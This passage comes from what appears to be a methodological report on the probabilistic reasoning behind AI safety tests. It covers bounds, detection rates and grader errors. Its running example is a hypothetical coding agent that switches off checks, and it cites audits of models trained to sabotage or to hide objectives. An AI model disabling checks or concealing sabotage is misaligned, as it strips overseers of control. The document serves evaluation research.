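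Suppose an engineer reads the logs and finds that the only suspicious event was probably a harmless restart. She is still 95% sure the model truly passed, and x is still 0.9. But she now thinks the model may well be safe even if the event did break the rules, so z has risen from 0.1 to 0.6. Jeffrey's rule with the old z would give 0.86. The correct figure is 0.855 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.885, which is within Sobel's interval.

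The interval holds only for the value of x used to compute it. If a blocked attempt to switch off a check led the company to lower x to 0.8, the correct interval would be 0.76 to 0.81, which lies entirely below the old one. An evaluator who kept quoting "at least 0.855" would be applying a valid inequality to an outdated value of x.

Pfeifer and Kleiter (2006) prove in *Inference in Conditional Probability Logic* that the probability of B given A doesn't limit the probability of B given both A and a further condition C, which can be anything from 0 to 1. The old x, which applies to models that passed, therefore doesn't limit the figure for models that passed and also tried to switch off a check. The company has to estimate that figure separately.

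Sobel's principle can also discard information that the company has, such as the z of 0.1 in the example. If nothing in the evaluation bears on z, Jeffrey's 0.86 is a better answer than an interval. If the evaluation is uninformative, y stays at 0.5 and Jeffrey's rule leaves the company's confidence at 0.5, but Sobel's principle allows anything from 0.45 to 0.95. The principle is more useful when the old figures are missing or the evaluation may have changed z by an unknown amount.

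### What "if it passes, it is safe" means

So far x has been a conditional probability. Ordinary logic reads "if it passes, it is safe" differently, as the claim that the model either did not pass or is safe. This is the material conditional, and only a model that passes and is unsafe makes it false. Its probability, m, is therefore 1 minus the probability of passing and being unsafe:

$$m=1-y(1-x)=1-0.95\times0.1=0.905$$

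Nilsson (1986), in *Probabilistic Logic*, derived bounds for this reading:

$$m+y-1\;\le\;P(S)\;\le\;m$$

The upper bound holds because the material conditional is true whenever the model is safe. For the lower bound, the conditional is false with probability 1 − m, and the model did not pass with probability 1 − y. The probability that at least one of these is the case is at most their sum, so the conditional is true and the model passed with probability at least m + y − 1, and the model is safe whenever both hold.

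Nilsson also gives a geometric argument. A model can pass or fail and be safe or unsafe, which makes four cases. Each case assigns 1 (true) or 0 (false) to the pass, the conditional and safety, so it is a point in three dimensions. The four points are the corners of a solid, and every consistent set of probabilities lies in or on that solid. Fixing y and m gives a vertical line, and the bounds on the probability of safety are the heights at which the line enters and leaves the solid.

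In *On Basic Probability Logic Inequalities*, Boričić Joksimović (2021) credits this inequality to the logician Theodore Hailperin and proves that no tighter bounds exist. P(S) reaches the lower bound when no failing model is safe (z = 0) and the upper bound when every failing model is safe (z = 1).

In the company's example, Nilsson's formula gives a lower bound of 0.905 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.855 and an upper bound of 0.905. This is the same interval as before, as it must be if m and x describe the same beliefs. But people state one number for an "if" sentence without saying whether they mean m or x. For a reviewer who is "90% sure that if it passed, it's safe", the bounds are 0.855 and 0.905 if her 0.9 is x, or 0.85 and 0.90 if it is m.

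That difference is small because the model probably passed, but it can be large when the model probably failed. Suppose that y is 0.05 and only one in five passing models is safe, so x is 0.2. Then m is 1 − 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.96. Someone could claim to be 96% sure that "if it passed, it is safe", mainly because the model almost certainly didn't pass. Pfeifer and Kleiter prefer the conditional probability partly because a high probability of a fail forces m to be high but doesn't limit x.

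Even George Boole, who helped found mathematical logic, confused the probability of a conditional with conditional probability. Boričić Joksimović quotes Hailperin's complaint that Boole set out to solve a problem about the former but solved one about the latter.

For a safety test, x is usually the better number to ask for, since it describes the models that pass. But m can be easier to estimate from some records. If a laboratory knows the share of all tested models that passed and later proved unsafe, m is 1 minus that share. Jahn and Scheutz (2023), in *Investigating a Generalization of Probabilistic Material Implication and Bayesian Conditionals*, compare the bounds each number gives when y is uncertain. The lower bound is better with x and the upper bound is better with m, but the two intervals have the same width.

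Suppose the company can say only that y is between 0.9 and 1. If it knows that x is 0.9, P(S) lies between 0.81 and 0.91. If it knows instead that m is 0.905, P(S) lies between 0.805 and 0.905. An assessor who wants to show that a model is safe enough cares about the lower bound. That bound is higher here when x is known, which is another reason to ask for x.

### Narrowing the interval

The upper bound of 0.905 assumes that every failing model is safe, although only 90% of passing models are. This would be a very odd safety test. If the company is willing to assume that a fail is no better news than a pass, z can't exceed x. The highest possible P(S) is then xy + x(1 − y), which is just x, and the interval becomes

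$$xy\;\le\;P(S)\;\le\;x$$

or 0.855 to 0.9. The assumption is reasonable for most tests, but it could be wrong if the models that pass are mainly the ones that are good at hiding their behaviour.

A smaller maximum for z lowers the upper bound further. If the company is sure that at most one failing model in five is safe, the upper bound is 0.855 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.865. None of these assumptions raises the lower bound. To raise it, the company would have to argue that some failing models are safe.

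Some methods choose a single value within the interval. Nilsson describes an approximation that gives the midpoint, 0.88 in this example. Fan uses maximum entropy, which spreads probability as evenly as the premises allow. This also gives the midpoint, because it divides the failing models equally between safe and unsafe. Both methods in effect set z to 0.5, compared with 0.1 in the company's example. This is an optimistic assumption about a model that has truly failed a safety test, though it may look neutral.

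### When x and y are ranges

Reviewers may also disagree about the premises. Suppose they put x anywhere from 0.85 to 0.95 and y anywhere from 0.90 to 0.98. Pfeifer and Kleiter give the resulting bounds. The lower bound is the product of the two lowest values:

$$0.85\times0.90=0.765$$

For the upper bound, it helps to write xy + 1 − y as 1 − y(1 − x). This is largest when x is as high as possible and y is as low as possible:

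$$1-0.90\times(1-0.95)=0.955$$

The lowest value of y therefore sets both ends of the interval. When a pass is less certain, a failure is more probable, and without z the failing models could all be safe or all be unsafe. The optimistic reviewer's 0.98 does not affect either bound. If the company also assumes z is no greater than x, the upper bound is the highest x, 0.95.

These are worst-case bounds, and typical values are less extreme. Pfeifer and Kleiter also measure an argument's strength by averaging its bounds over all premise probabilities above some level, treating those probabilities as equally likely. If both premises have probabilities between 0.9 and 1, the average lower bound is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90, but the guaranteed lower bound is 0.81. The average fairly summarizes how strong the argument usually is, but it doesn't justify telling a release committee that this model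 is at least 90% likely to be safe.

*Degradation in Probability Logic* describes how arguments with three or more premises can produce wider intervals than arguments with two, which matters when an evaluator combines several tests.

### What the bounds mean for a release decision

Whether an interval is narrow enough depends on what the company will do with it. Suppose that releasing an unsafe model costs L times as much as needlessly delaying a safe one. If the cost of a needless delay is 1, releasing the model has an expected cost of L(1 − P(S)), and delaying it has an expected cost of P(S). Releasing is no more costly than delaying when

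$$P(S)\;\ge\;\frac{L}{1+L}$$

The company can compare this threshold with its interval of 0.855 to 0.905.

| L | P(S) needed for release | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.833 | release, whatever z is |
| 8 | 0.889 | depends on z |
| 100 | 0.990 | delay, whatever z is |

The interval is enough to decide whether to release if L is below about 5.9 or above about 9.5. In the middle row, the company should release only if z is at least 0.68, so it would be worth finding out whether failing models are often safe. For L = 100, that research would not change the decision. The company would need a better test, because even if it read every log and became certain of the pass, P(S) would rise only to 0.9.

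If the company has no information about z, it can justify a release only with the lower bound, xy. Since xy can't exceed x or y, both must be at least 0.99 to guarantee a 0.99 probability of safety, and in practice they must be higher. If both are 0.99, the bound is only about 0.98. If they are equal, each must be about 0.995. Even if the company is 99.9% sure of the pass, x must be about 0.991.

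The lower bound is always at least 1 − (1 − x) − (1 − y), so if the doubt about the test and the doubt about the pass total 1%, P(S) is at least 99%. Boričić Joksimović credits a rule of this kind, stated with the material conditional, to the philosopher Patrick Suppes. A company can use the rule to decide how much of its acceptable risk to allow for each premise.

The company's current test and log reader fall far short of this standard. Starting from even odds, an x of about 0.995 requires safe models to pass about 200 times as often as unsafe ones, and they now pass only nine times as often. If a true pass and a true fail are also equally likely at first, the log reader must be about 200 times as likely to print "pass" after a true pass as after a true fail, compared with 19 times now. A company that was already 95% confident in the model from prior evidence would need a likelihood ratio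 of only about 10.5 to reach the same x, but it would have to justify that 95%.

A very good test can't make up for a doubtful pass either. With x = 0.999 and y = 0.95, the lower bound is 0.949. To reach 0.99, the company would have to show that at least 82% of models that truly fail are safe, which few evaluators would want to argue about their own test.

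## Bounds from the claim that an unsafe model would have failed (modus tollens)

An evaluator can also argue that an unsafe model would probably have failed this test, that this model probably passed, and that it is therefore probably safe. This argument uses the detection rate d in place of x. d looks easier to defend than x because the evaluator can measure it on models known to be unsafe, without judging how likely this model was to be safe.

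The company has d = 0.9 and y = 0.95, and the best bound that uses only these two numbers gives a probability of safety of at least 0.944. This contradicts the 0.86 from Jeffrey conditioning. The formula for the bound is sound, but the company measured d before it had this model's result, and that value no longer applies.

### Where the argument works

Suppose the company also hosts 10,000 customised versions of its agent, each trained further by a different customer. It runs the test on all of them, reads every log and finds that 500 (5%) truly failed. It knows that the test catches 90% of the unsafe versions in this population. It doesn't know the false-alarm rate, so it can't tell how many of the 500 are unsafe.

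If there are N unsafe versions, 0.9N of them failed. Only 500 versions failed, so 0.9N is at most 500 and N is at most 555. At most 5.6% of the versions are unsafe, so at least 94.4% are safe. In the worst case, all 500 failing versions are unsafe and about 55 more unsafe versions passed.

This is the same 0.944 as before, and here it is correct because d and y are both shares of the same 10,000 versions. A version picked at random is also safe with probability at least 0.944, as long as nobody has looked up its test result. A version known to have passed is safe with probability at least 0.994, because at most about 55 of the 9,500 versions that passed are unsafe. For a version known to have failed, these numbers give no lower limit above zero.

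How much the company can conclude depends on the detection rate. The table keeps the share of failing versions at 5%.

| Detection rate d | Largest possible share of unsafe versions |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 5.1% |
| 0.9 | 5.6% |
| 0.5 | 10% |
| 0.1 | 50% |
| 0.05 | 100% |
| 0.02 | 96.9% |

With d = 0.05, every version could be unsafe, because an entirely unsafe population would also have a failure rate of 5%. With d = 0.02, an entirely unsafe population would fail only 2% of the time, so some of the failures must come from safe versions.

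If the company also knew the false-alarm rate, it could replace the bound with an exact figure. With a false-alarm rate of 2%, the share u of unsafe versions satisfies 0.9u + 0.02(1 − u) = 0.05, which makes u about 3.4%.

### Wagner's theorem

The mathematician Carl Wagner proved the general result in 2004. The derivation has two steps. The probability that a model is unsafe and truly failed is d × P(U), and it can't exceed the probability that the model truly failed, which is 1 − y. The probability that a model is unsafe and truly passed is (1 − d) × P(U), and it can't exceed y. Therefore

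$$P(U)\le\frac{1-y}{d}\qquad\text{and}\qquad P(U)\le\frac{y}{1-d}$$

Both limits always hold, and the smaller one matters. If d + y is at least 1, that is the limit on the left, and otherwise it is the one on the right. Subtracting from 1 gives the lower bound on safety:

$$P(S)\ge\begin{cases}\dfrac{d+y-1}{d} & \text{if } d+y\ge 1\\[2ex]\dfrac{1-d-y}{1-d} & \text{if } d+y<1\end{cases}$$

The bound on the top line is the worst case in which every failing model is unsafe. The bound below it is the worst case in which every passing model is unsafe, as in the last row of the table. Both cases are consistent with the given d and y, so tightening the bound requires more information.

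The upper bound on P(S) is 1, because d and y are compatible with there being no unsafe models and every failure being a false alarm. *Degradation in Probability Logic*, which restates and proves the theorem, notes that Wagner's upper bound was different. He defined a conditional probability as a ratio, and if P(U) is zero, the ratio that defines d is zero divided by zero. If conditional probability isn't defined as a ratio, unsafe models can have a detection rate even when the evaluator is certain that there aren't any. The difference doesn't matter in practice, because P(S) can be arbitrarily close to 1 under either definition.

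Jahn and Scheutz (2023), in *Generalizing Probabilistic Material Implication and Bayesian Conditionals*, derive the same limits from the modus ponens bounds. They take the bounds that P(U) and the rule "if the model is unsafe, it fails" set on the probability of a fail, and solve them for P(U). The lower and upper modus ponens bounds both become upper limits on P(U), so an evaluator with only d and y can show that a model is probably safe but never that it is probably unsafe.

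The inputs can also be ranges. If reviewers put the detection rate between 0.8 and 0.95 and the share of failing versions between 4% and 5%, the worst case combines the lowest detection rate with the highest share of failures. At most 0.05/0.8, or 6.25%, of the versions are then unsafe.

### The mistake with a single model

A reviewer might say of the single coding agent that the log reader passed, "An unsafe model fails this test nine times in ten, and we're 95% sure this one passed, so we can be at least 94% sure it's safe." Similar arguments sometimes appear in published assessments. The table compares the result of Wagner's formula, using the old d of 0.9, with the correct probability of safety for different values of y.

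| y | "At least" figure with the old d | Correct P(S) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 0.95 | 0.944 | 0.86 |
| 0.8 | 0.778 | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 0.444 | 0.5 |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.14 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 |

A lower bound should never exceed the correct value, but this one does in every row except y = 0.5, where the company has learned nothing from the evaluation. The last row is absurd because the formula implies that a model that has certainly failed a safety test is certainly safe.

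A detection rate of d = 0.9 gives an unsafe model a 10% chance of having passed. If the company is certain that this model did not pass, but still holds that an unsafe model would have had a 10% chance of passing, then to be consistent it must conclude that the model has no chance of being unsafe. The same conclusion follows if the company is certain that the model passed, but still holds that an unsafe model would have had a 90% chance of failing. In both cases the company should have given up the old detection rate when it learned the result.

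The earlier count of 2,000 models gives the new detection rate. The log reader reported a pass for 95 unsafe models that had truly passed and 45 that had truly failed. Among unsafe models with a reported pass, the share that truly failed is therefore

$$P_{\text{new}}(F\mid U)=\frac{45}{95+45}=0.321$$

The test has not become worse at detecting unsafe models. The company now knows that this model got a reported pass, and most of the unsafe models that get one are among those that the test missed. With the new value, Wagner's formula gives

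$$P(S)\ge\frac{0.321+0.95-1}{0.321}=0.844$$

This is below 0.86, as it should be.

Working in odds gives the new rate more quickly. Before the report, the odds that an unsafe model truly failed were 9 to 1. A reported pass divides those odds by 19, the log reader's likelihood ratio. The new odds are 9 to 19, so the new rate is 9/28, or about 0.321. This shortcut assumes, as before, that the log reader is equally accurate on safe and unsafe models.

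The corrected bound is useful when the false-alarm rate is unknown, because it needs only the old detection rate, the log reader's ratio of 19 and y. If the company knew from similar models that about half truly pass, but didn't know how often safe models fail, it could still say that the probability of safety is at least 0.844. As the pass becomes certain, though, the new d falls to zero. At y = 1 the theorem gives only P(S) ≥ 0, and the company has to use P(S|T) instead.

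Using the old detection rate causes a larger error when the model was probably unsafe before the test. In the earlier example with P(S) = 0.05, a pass known with certainty raised the probability of safety to only 0.32. If a better grader made the company 95% sure that the model had truly passed, Jeffrey's rule would give about 0.31. Wagner's formula with the old d would still give 0.944, because it has no term for the prior probability of safety.

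### Why x survives the result and d does not

Both x and z are probabilities of safety given the test's true outcome, so learning about the outcome need not change them. The detection rate d is the probability of an outcome given that the model is unsafe, and the evaluation was meant to change the company's beliefs about the outcome. If x and z stay the same, d can stay the same only if the evaluation was uninformative or d was already 0 or 1.

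The exception for d = 1 is ordinary modus tollens. If every unsafe model fails, every model that passed is safe, whatever the log reader prints. The bound is then y, so the company can be at least 95% sure that the model is safe. The bound can be much lower when d = 0.9, because some unsafe models then pass, and a report of a pass makes them a larger share of the unsafe models still in question, which lowers d.

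Reading "if it is unsafe, it failed" as a material conditional doesn't avoid the problem. The conditional then has the same probability m as "if it passed, it is safe", so Nilsson's bounds apply. Before the evaluation, 5% of models were unsafe and would pass, so m was 0.95. With y = 0.95, this gives an interval from 0.90 to 0.95, which doesn't contain the correct 0.86. The company has to use the current m of 0.905, which gives the same interval as modus ponens.

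People are less willing to accept modus tollens than modus ponens. Eva, Hartmann and Singmann, in *A New Probabilistic Explanation of the Modus Ponens–Modus Tollens Asymmetry*, cite a meta-analysis in which participants accepted modus ponens 97% of the time and modus tollens 74% of the time. Those experiments told people to treat the premises as true, so their reluctance was a logical mistake. Some reluctance makes sense when the premises are uncertain. The psychologists Oaksford and Chater proposed that learning the second premise of modus tollens lowers people's probability for the first. Eva and colleagues object that this account doesn't specify how people revise the probability, and that its main motivation was to fit the data. That may be a fair criticism of the account as a description of how people think, but the company can use Bayes' theorem, which gives the fall from 0.9 to 0.321.

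Eva and colleagues also discuss a car that won't start. If we assume that the car starts whenever you turn the key, it follows by modus tollens that you didn't turn the key. Most people would conclude instead that the car is broken. In their model, that is the better conclusion unless a broken car was initially less likely than a failure to turn the key. Similarly, when a company hears that its agent has passed, either the agent is safe or the test missed an unsafe model. If the pass is certain, the first explanation is nine times as likely as the second, a ratio that can't be calculated from the detection rate alone.

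### Contraditioning

Sobel based his principle for updating with x held fixed on the modus ponens bounds. He also described a principle based on Wagner's theorem, in which the evaluator holds d fixed, changes the probability of a true pass to y, and requires the new probability of safety to be within Wagner's bounds. He suggested calling this "contraditioning" and thought it was often inappropriate in practice.

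Sobel's example of a misuse comes from physics. Some people argue that chance probably did not set the constants of nature, because chance would have been extremely unlikely to produce constants that allow life, and we are now nearly certain that they do. In terms of the test, U is "chance set the constants" and F is "the constants rule out life". The detection rate is close to 1 and we are almost sure that F is false, so contraditioning would make the chance theory almost certainly wrong. Sobel denied that anyone can dismiss a theory merely because it made something improbable that we are now nearly sure of. The low probability applied before we knew that the constants allow life. Someone who knows this and still takes the chance theory seriously no longer thinks that the constants probably rule out life if the theory is true.

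Contraditioning is correct when the new evidence doesn't change d, which happens if the evidence bears on the test outcome only through the model's safety. Suppose that, before running the test, the company learns that a new training method has worked well on similar models, and raises P(S) from 0.5 to 0.9. It has learned nothing about how unsafe models behave in the test, so d is still 0.9. The probability of a true pass rises from 0.5 to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and Wagner's formula gives P(S) ≥ 0.8. The bound holds but is no use here, because the company needed P(S) to calculate y.

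In the population case, contraditioning is both correct and useful. The company might guess that 20% of the customised versions would truly fail, then test them and find that only 5% do. Its estimate of y for a version picked at random rises from 0.8 to 0.95. If the results don't change its view of how often unsafe versions fail, the lower bound on the share of safe versions rises from 77.8% to 94.4%. The company learns the failure rate directly, without first estimating how many versions are safe.

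### Sober's objection

In *Intelligent Design and Probability Reasoning* (2002), the philosopher Elliott Sober argues that, unlike modus ponens, modus tollens has no probabilistic counterpart. He was answering the claim that evolutionary theory is probably false because it makes certain complex features of organisms very improbable, but his argument applies to any hypothesis that assigns probabilities to observations.

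Sober first has to repair modus ponens by giving each probability a date. Suppose an honest friend with good eyesight tells you that a roulette ball landed on double zero. Double zero is very probable given the report, although it is improbable on any spin you know nothing about. In Sober's repaired version, you start with a high probability for Y given X. If you then learn X and nothing else that bears on Y, updating by ordinary conditioning gives you a high new probability for Y. In the company's case, x = 0.9 before the test becomes P(S) = 0.9 once the company is certain that the model passed.

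The matching version of modus tollens uses the same assumptions about learning and updating. The company starts with a high probability that an unsafe model fails, learns that this model passed, and concludes that it is probably safe. Sober uses a pack of cards to show that this conclusion does not follow. If the pack is normal and you draw at random, the probability of drawing something other than the seven of hearts is 51/52. If you then draw the seven of hearts, you can't conclude from this alone that the pack is probably abnormal or the draw rigged.

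The argument still fails when the observation is even less probable. Sober imagines 3,800 spins of a roulette wheel with 100 double zeros, exactly the proportion a fair wheel should produce. The probability of that precise sequence on a fair wheel is less than 1 in 10^200. A theory that predicts many separate events well will usually give a tiny probability to the exact combination that occurs. Likewise, the precise contents of the coding test's 200 logs are extremely improbable whether or not the model is safe.

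Sober also rejects the weaker claim that a pass must at least make safety more probable than it was before, using an example from the statistician Richard Royall. You want to know whether an urn contains 2% white balls, and you draw a white one. That draw was improbable if your hypothesis is true, but if the only alternative is that the urn contains 0.0001% white balls, it is strong evidence for your hypothesis, which made it 20,000 times as probable as the alternative did.

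A safety test could go wrong in the same way. Suppose unsafe models pass it 10% of the time, but the jobs are so contrived that safe models pass only 5% of the time. The detection rate is still 0.9, and a reviewer can truthfully say that an unsafe model would probably have failed. Yet a true pass lowers the probability of safety from 0.5 to about 0.33. To know whether a true pass is evidence for or against safety, the company also needs the pass rate of safe models. Sober draws a general rule from such cases, known as the law of likelihood: an observation favours one hypothesis over another if and only if it is more probable on the first than on the second.

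The objection also applies to some interpretations of significance tests. The statistician R. A. Fisher wrote that when we observe something that a theory makes very improbable, either an exceptionally rare chance has occurred or the theory is untrue. Sober accepts this, but denies that the observation is therefore evidence against the theory. In the same way, "either the model is safe, or it is one of the few unsafe models that pass" is true of any model that passed, so the company can't use it to judge which is more likely. Not all statisticians accept this criticism. *A Note on Statistical Hypothesis Testing* (Widaman, 2023) rejects, in its full title, the claim that making modus tollens probabilistic invalidates its force.

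### How Wagner's theorem fits with the objection

Wagner proved a probabilistic modus tollens and Sober argued that there isn't one, but their premises are different.

| Argument | Where the conditional probability comes from | What the company learns | What follows for P(S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic modus ponens | x, before the result | a certain pass and nothing else relevant | equal to x |
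| Probabilistic modus tollens | d, before the result | a certain pass and nothing else relevant | no limit |
| Wagner's theorem | d, from the same beliefs as y | nothing; y can have any value | at least Wagner's bound |

Wagner's theorem applies to beliefs held at the same time. If the company holds that d and y are both close to 1, it must also hold at that moment that the model is probably safe. Eva and Hartmann (2018), in *Bayesian Argumentation and the Value of Logical Validity*, call bounds of this kind "purely synchronic", meaning that they limit what someone can consistently believe at one time but don't specify how to change a belief after learning something.

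The theorem therefore only partly answers Sober. It shows that modus tollens has a valid form for uncertain premises, but it doesn't rescue the argument he attacks. If the company still has d = 0.9 after an evaluation that made y 0.95, it must already believe that the model has at most a 5.6% chance of being unsafe. The detection rate from before the test doesn't justify that belief, so the company needs some other reason for it. In practice, this difference from modus ponens matters more than the width of either interval. With modus ponens, the company can keep its value of x from before the test, so long as the evaluation revealed nothing else about the model's safety.

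### Checking whether d and y belong together

Before using Wagner's formula, an evaluator should check whether d and y describe the same state of belief. Once a model's result is in, the evaluator can do this by asking what share of the unsafe models that would have produced the same evidence actually failed. For the company's agent, the answer is 32%. Anyone who answers 90% is probably thinking of unsafe models in general, before the log reader has reported on them.

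| d describes | y describes | Can they go in the formula together? |
|---|---|---|
| unsafe versions in a population | all versions in that population | yes |
| unsafe models before any report | this model after a reported pass | no |
| unsafe models with a reported pass | this model after a reported pass | yes |

The false-alarm rate allows a quick check. In any one set of beliefs, the probability of a true pass is a weighted average of the pass rates of safe and unsafe models, so it lies between them. Before the report, those rates were 0.9 and 0.1. The company's y of 0.95 is outside that range, so it must belong to a different state of belief from the two error rates. Solving for P(S) anyway gives (0.95 − 0.1)/(0.9 − 0.1), or about 1.06, which can't be a probability.

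The numbers may not match even when y is inside the range. For example, y = 0.8 passes the check, but the old detection rate gives a lower bound of 0.778 when the correct probability is 0.74. The evaluator therefore also has to find out when each number was estimated. Jahn and Scheutz give similar advice for networks of probabilistic rules. They recommend always computing a bound from the most recent data, because the order in which updates arrive can change the answer. If nobody can supply a current value for d, the evaluator should use Bayes' theorem instead of Wagner's formula, with the old detection rate, the false-alarm rate and the probability of safety before the test.

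## Estimating detection rates, grader errors and prior beliefs

To use Bayes' theorem on a real model, an evaluator needs a detection rate, a false-alarm rate, the grader's error rates and a prior probability that the model is safe. In the coding example, the company made these numbers up. A real evaluator can measure some of them and has to estimate the rest by judgment.

### Running the test on models known to be unsafe

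The direct way to estimate a detection rate is to run the test on models already known to be unsafe, called positive controls, and count how many fail. Researchers usually have to build these controls by training an ordinary model to misbehave in a chosen way. Running the test on models known to be acceptable gives an estimate of the false-alarm rate.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested the audit that Anthropic performs before it releases a model. A human working with an automated auditing agent identified all three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic, and flagged neither of two benign ones. The saboteurs had no training in hiding what they did, so they were easier to catch than a careful saboteur would be.

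Five models is also a very small sample. An audit that catches 37% of such saboteurs would catch three out of three about 5% of the time. To show with the usual 95% confidence that its test has a detection rate of at least 0.9, the company would need to run the test on 29 independently built unsafe models and catch every one.

Laplace's rule of succession gives a usable estimate from a small sample by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the count. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026) use it for driving software when they have no better information, in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*. Three detections out of three become four out of five, a rate of 0.8, and zero false alarms out of two become one out of four, a rate of 0.25. A clean audit would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.75/0.2 = 3.75, compared with nine for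 the company's test.

The choice of controls matters as well as their number. In an earlier blind exercise, Anthropic had four teams investigate one model with a hidden objective, and three teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (2026). That result covers only one model, so it can't show how many kinds of unsafe model the teams would catch. *AuditBench* therefore supplies a suite of models with different hidden behaviours. *How to train your model organism* (2026) audited 163 models with planted biases. Audits that used only the models' outputs succeeded much more often on models whose written reasoning mentioned the bias. A detection rate measured on one set of controls may not apply to another, and it is unclear whether any of these controls resemble a model that became unsafe by accident.

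### The gap between the two rates

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much evidence a clean safety test can provide. The paper is single-author and mostly analytic, and its harm rates are assumptions. Kaur measures evidence in bits, where one bit doubles or halves the odds. If a testing campaign finds harm in 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, a clean campaign is nine times as likely from an acceptable model as from an unsafe one, which is 3.17 bits. The company's example uses the same rates.

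If the campaign also finds harm in 85% of acceptable models, a clean result provides only 0.58 bits. Five such clean campaigns provide 2.92 bits, less than one of the better kind. If the campaign finds harm equally often in acceptable and unacceptable models, a clean result provides no evidence, however high the detection rate is.

According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build models that could serve as positive controls, but almost none report how often their tests catch these models. The false-alarm rate is harder to measure because someone first has to establish that a model is safe. An evaluator who can't estimate the rate can use an upper limit. If the company knew only that safe models fail at most 30% of the time, the likelihood ratio of a true pass would be at least 0.7/0.1 = 7.

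Bits of evidence from separate campaigns add up only if the campaigns are independent. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, each based on the previous reply, has run one trial. A second trial needs a different operator and must carry nothing over from the first.

### What zero failures show

Often an evaluator has no controls, only a count of prompts and no harmful responses. If each response is harmful with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of n clean responses is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound on the harm rate:

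$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

This approximation is called the rule of three. AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, so a run with no harmful responses gives an upper bound on the harmful response rate of 0.57%, or about one in 174. For the company's 200 jobs, the bound is 1.5%.

The company's definition of safety is much stricter than that. Suppose the agent does 10,000 real jobs in six months. At a rate of 1.5%, it would switch off checks in about 150 of them. Even at a rate of one job in 10,000, it would have a 63% chance of switching off checks at least once in those six months. It would also have a 98% chance of passing all 200 test jobs.

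By the same arithmetic, the 200-job test has the company's detection rate of 0.9 if an unsafe model switches off a check in about 1.1% of jobs. If the model does so in only 0.1% of jobs, the detection rate is 0.18. A positive control that misbehaves constantly will therefore overstate how well the test catches models that rarely misbehave.

Kaur also calculates how many clean prompts an evaluator needs. The second column of the table gives the number of prompts at which a model with the stated harm rate has less than a 5% chance of a clean run. The other columns give the number needed to shift the odds by a given factor towards half that harm rate.

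| Harm rate | Clean run less than 5% likely | Odds × 2 | Odds × 10 | Odds × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 items, which is enough for every standard in the first row but far too few for any in the third. The last three columns compare only two rates, so even a hundredfold shift favours a 0.5% harm rate over a 1% one and doesn't show that the model is harmless.

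This choice of hypotheses can produce odd results. Kaur calculates that, at a 1% harm rate, a clean run of 520 prompts provides 1.4 times as much evidence as a run with one harmful response. But both results favour the lower rate, because a 1% rate would produce about five harmful responses on average and a 0.5% rate would produce two or three. The comparison is therefore no reason to dismiss a failure as weak evidence of danger.

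### Clustered prompts

The table assumes that the prompts are independent, but test writers often produce many variations on one template, and a model tends to treat them alike. The usual correction divides the number of prompts by

$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between responses to the same template, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The company's 200 jobs would then be worth about 59 independent ones, and the upper bound on the harm rate would rise from 1.5% to about 5%. Kaur treats this as a rough guide and recommends a statistical model of the clustering for the reported bound.

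Published results often leave out the information needed for this correction. Kaur's example is the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reports that 4 of 328 prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses. A reader therefore can't calculate the share of responses that were harmful, which matters more to users than the share of prompts that produced one.

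An upper bound on the harm rate also applies only to prompts like the tested ones. It does not limit the harm rate in real use without a separate argument that users send similar prompts.

### Correcting for the grader's errors

So far the count of harmful responses has been exact. If a grader produced it, the evaluator needs the grader's sensitivity, the share of true violations it flags, and its specificity, the share of clean runs it leaves alone. The flagged runs are the true violations it caught plus the clean runs it flagged by mistake:

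$$\text{flagged rate}=\text{sensitivity}\times\text{true rate}+(1-\text{specificity})\times(1-\text{true rate})$$

Solving for the true rate gives a correction that epidemiologists have used since 1978:

$$\text{true rate}=\frac{\text{flagged rate}+\text{specificity}-1}{\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1}$$

Suppose a grader has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.98, and flags 3% of runs. The corrected rate is 0.01/0.88, or about 1.1%. If it flags 1.5%, the formula gives −0.6%. The result is negative because this grader flags 2% of clean runs by mistake, so even a model with no violations would have 2% of its runs flagged on average. With a result of 1.5%, the evaluator can't distinguish the true rate from zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses the correction for a different task, sets negative results to zero. That is a sensible convention,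 but a reader could mistake the zero for a finding that the model commits no violations.

An interval avoids this misunderstanding. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives one that allows for chance in both the test and the sample used to measure the grader. Suppose the grader flagged 30 of 1,000 runs, and when people checked it, it caught 45 of 50 violations and wrongly flagged 2 of 100 clean runs. The 95% interval for the true rate is then 0 to about 4.1%. If the check had included 1,000 clean runs, with 20 wrongly flagged, the upper end would fall to about 2.9%. When violations are rare, checking more clean runs improves the estimate far more than checking more violations. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) addresses how to certify that the rate of unsafe responses is below a set limit when the grader makes mistakes.

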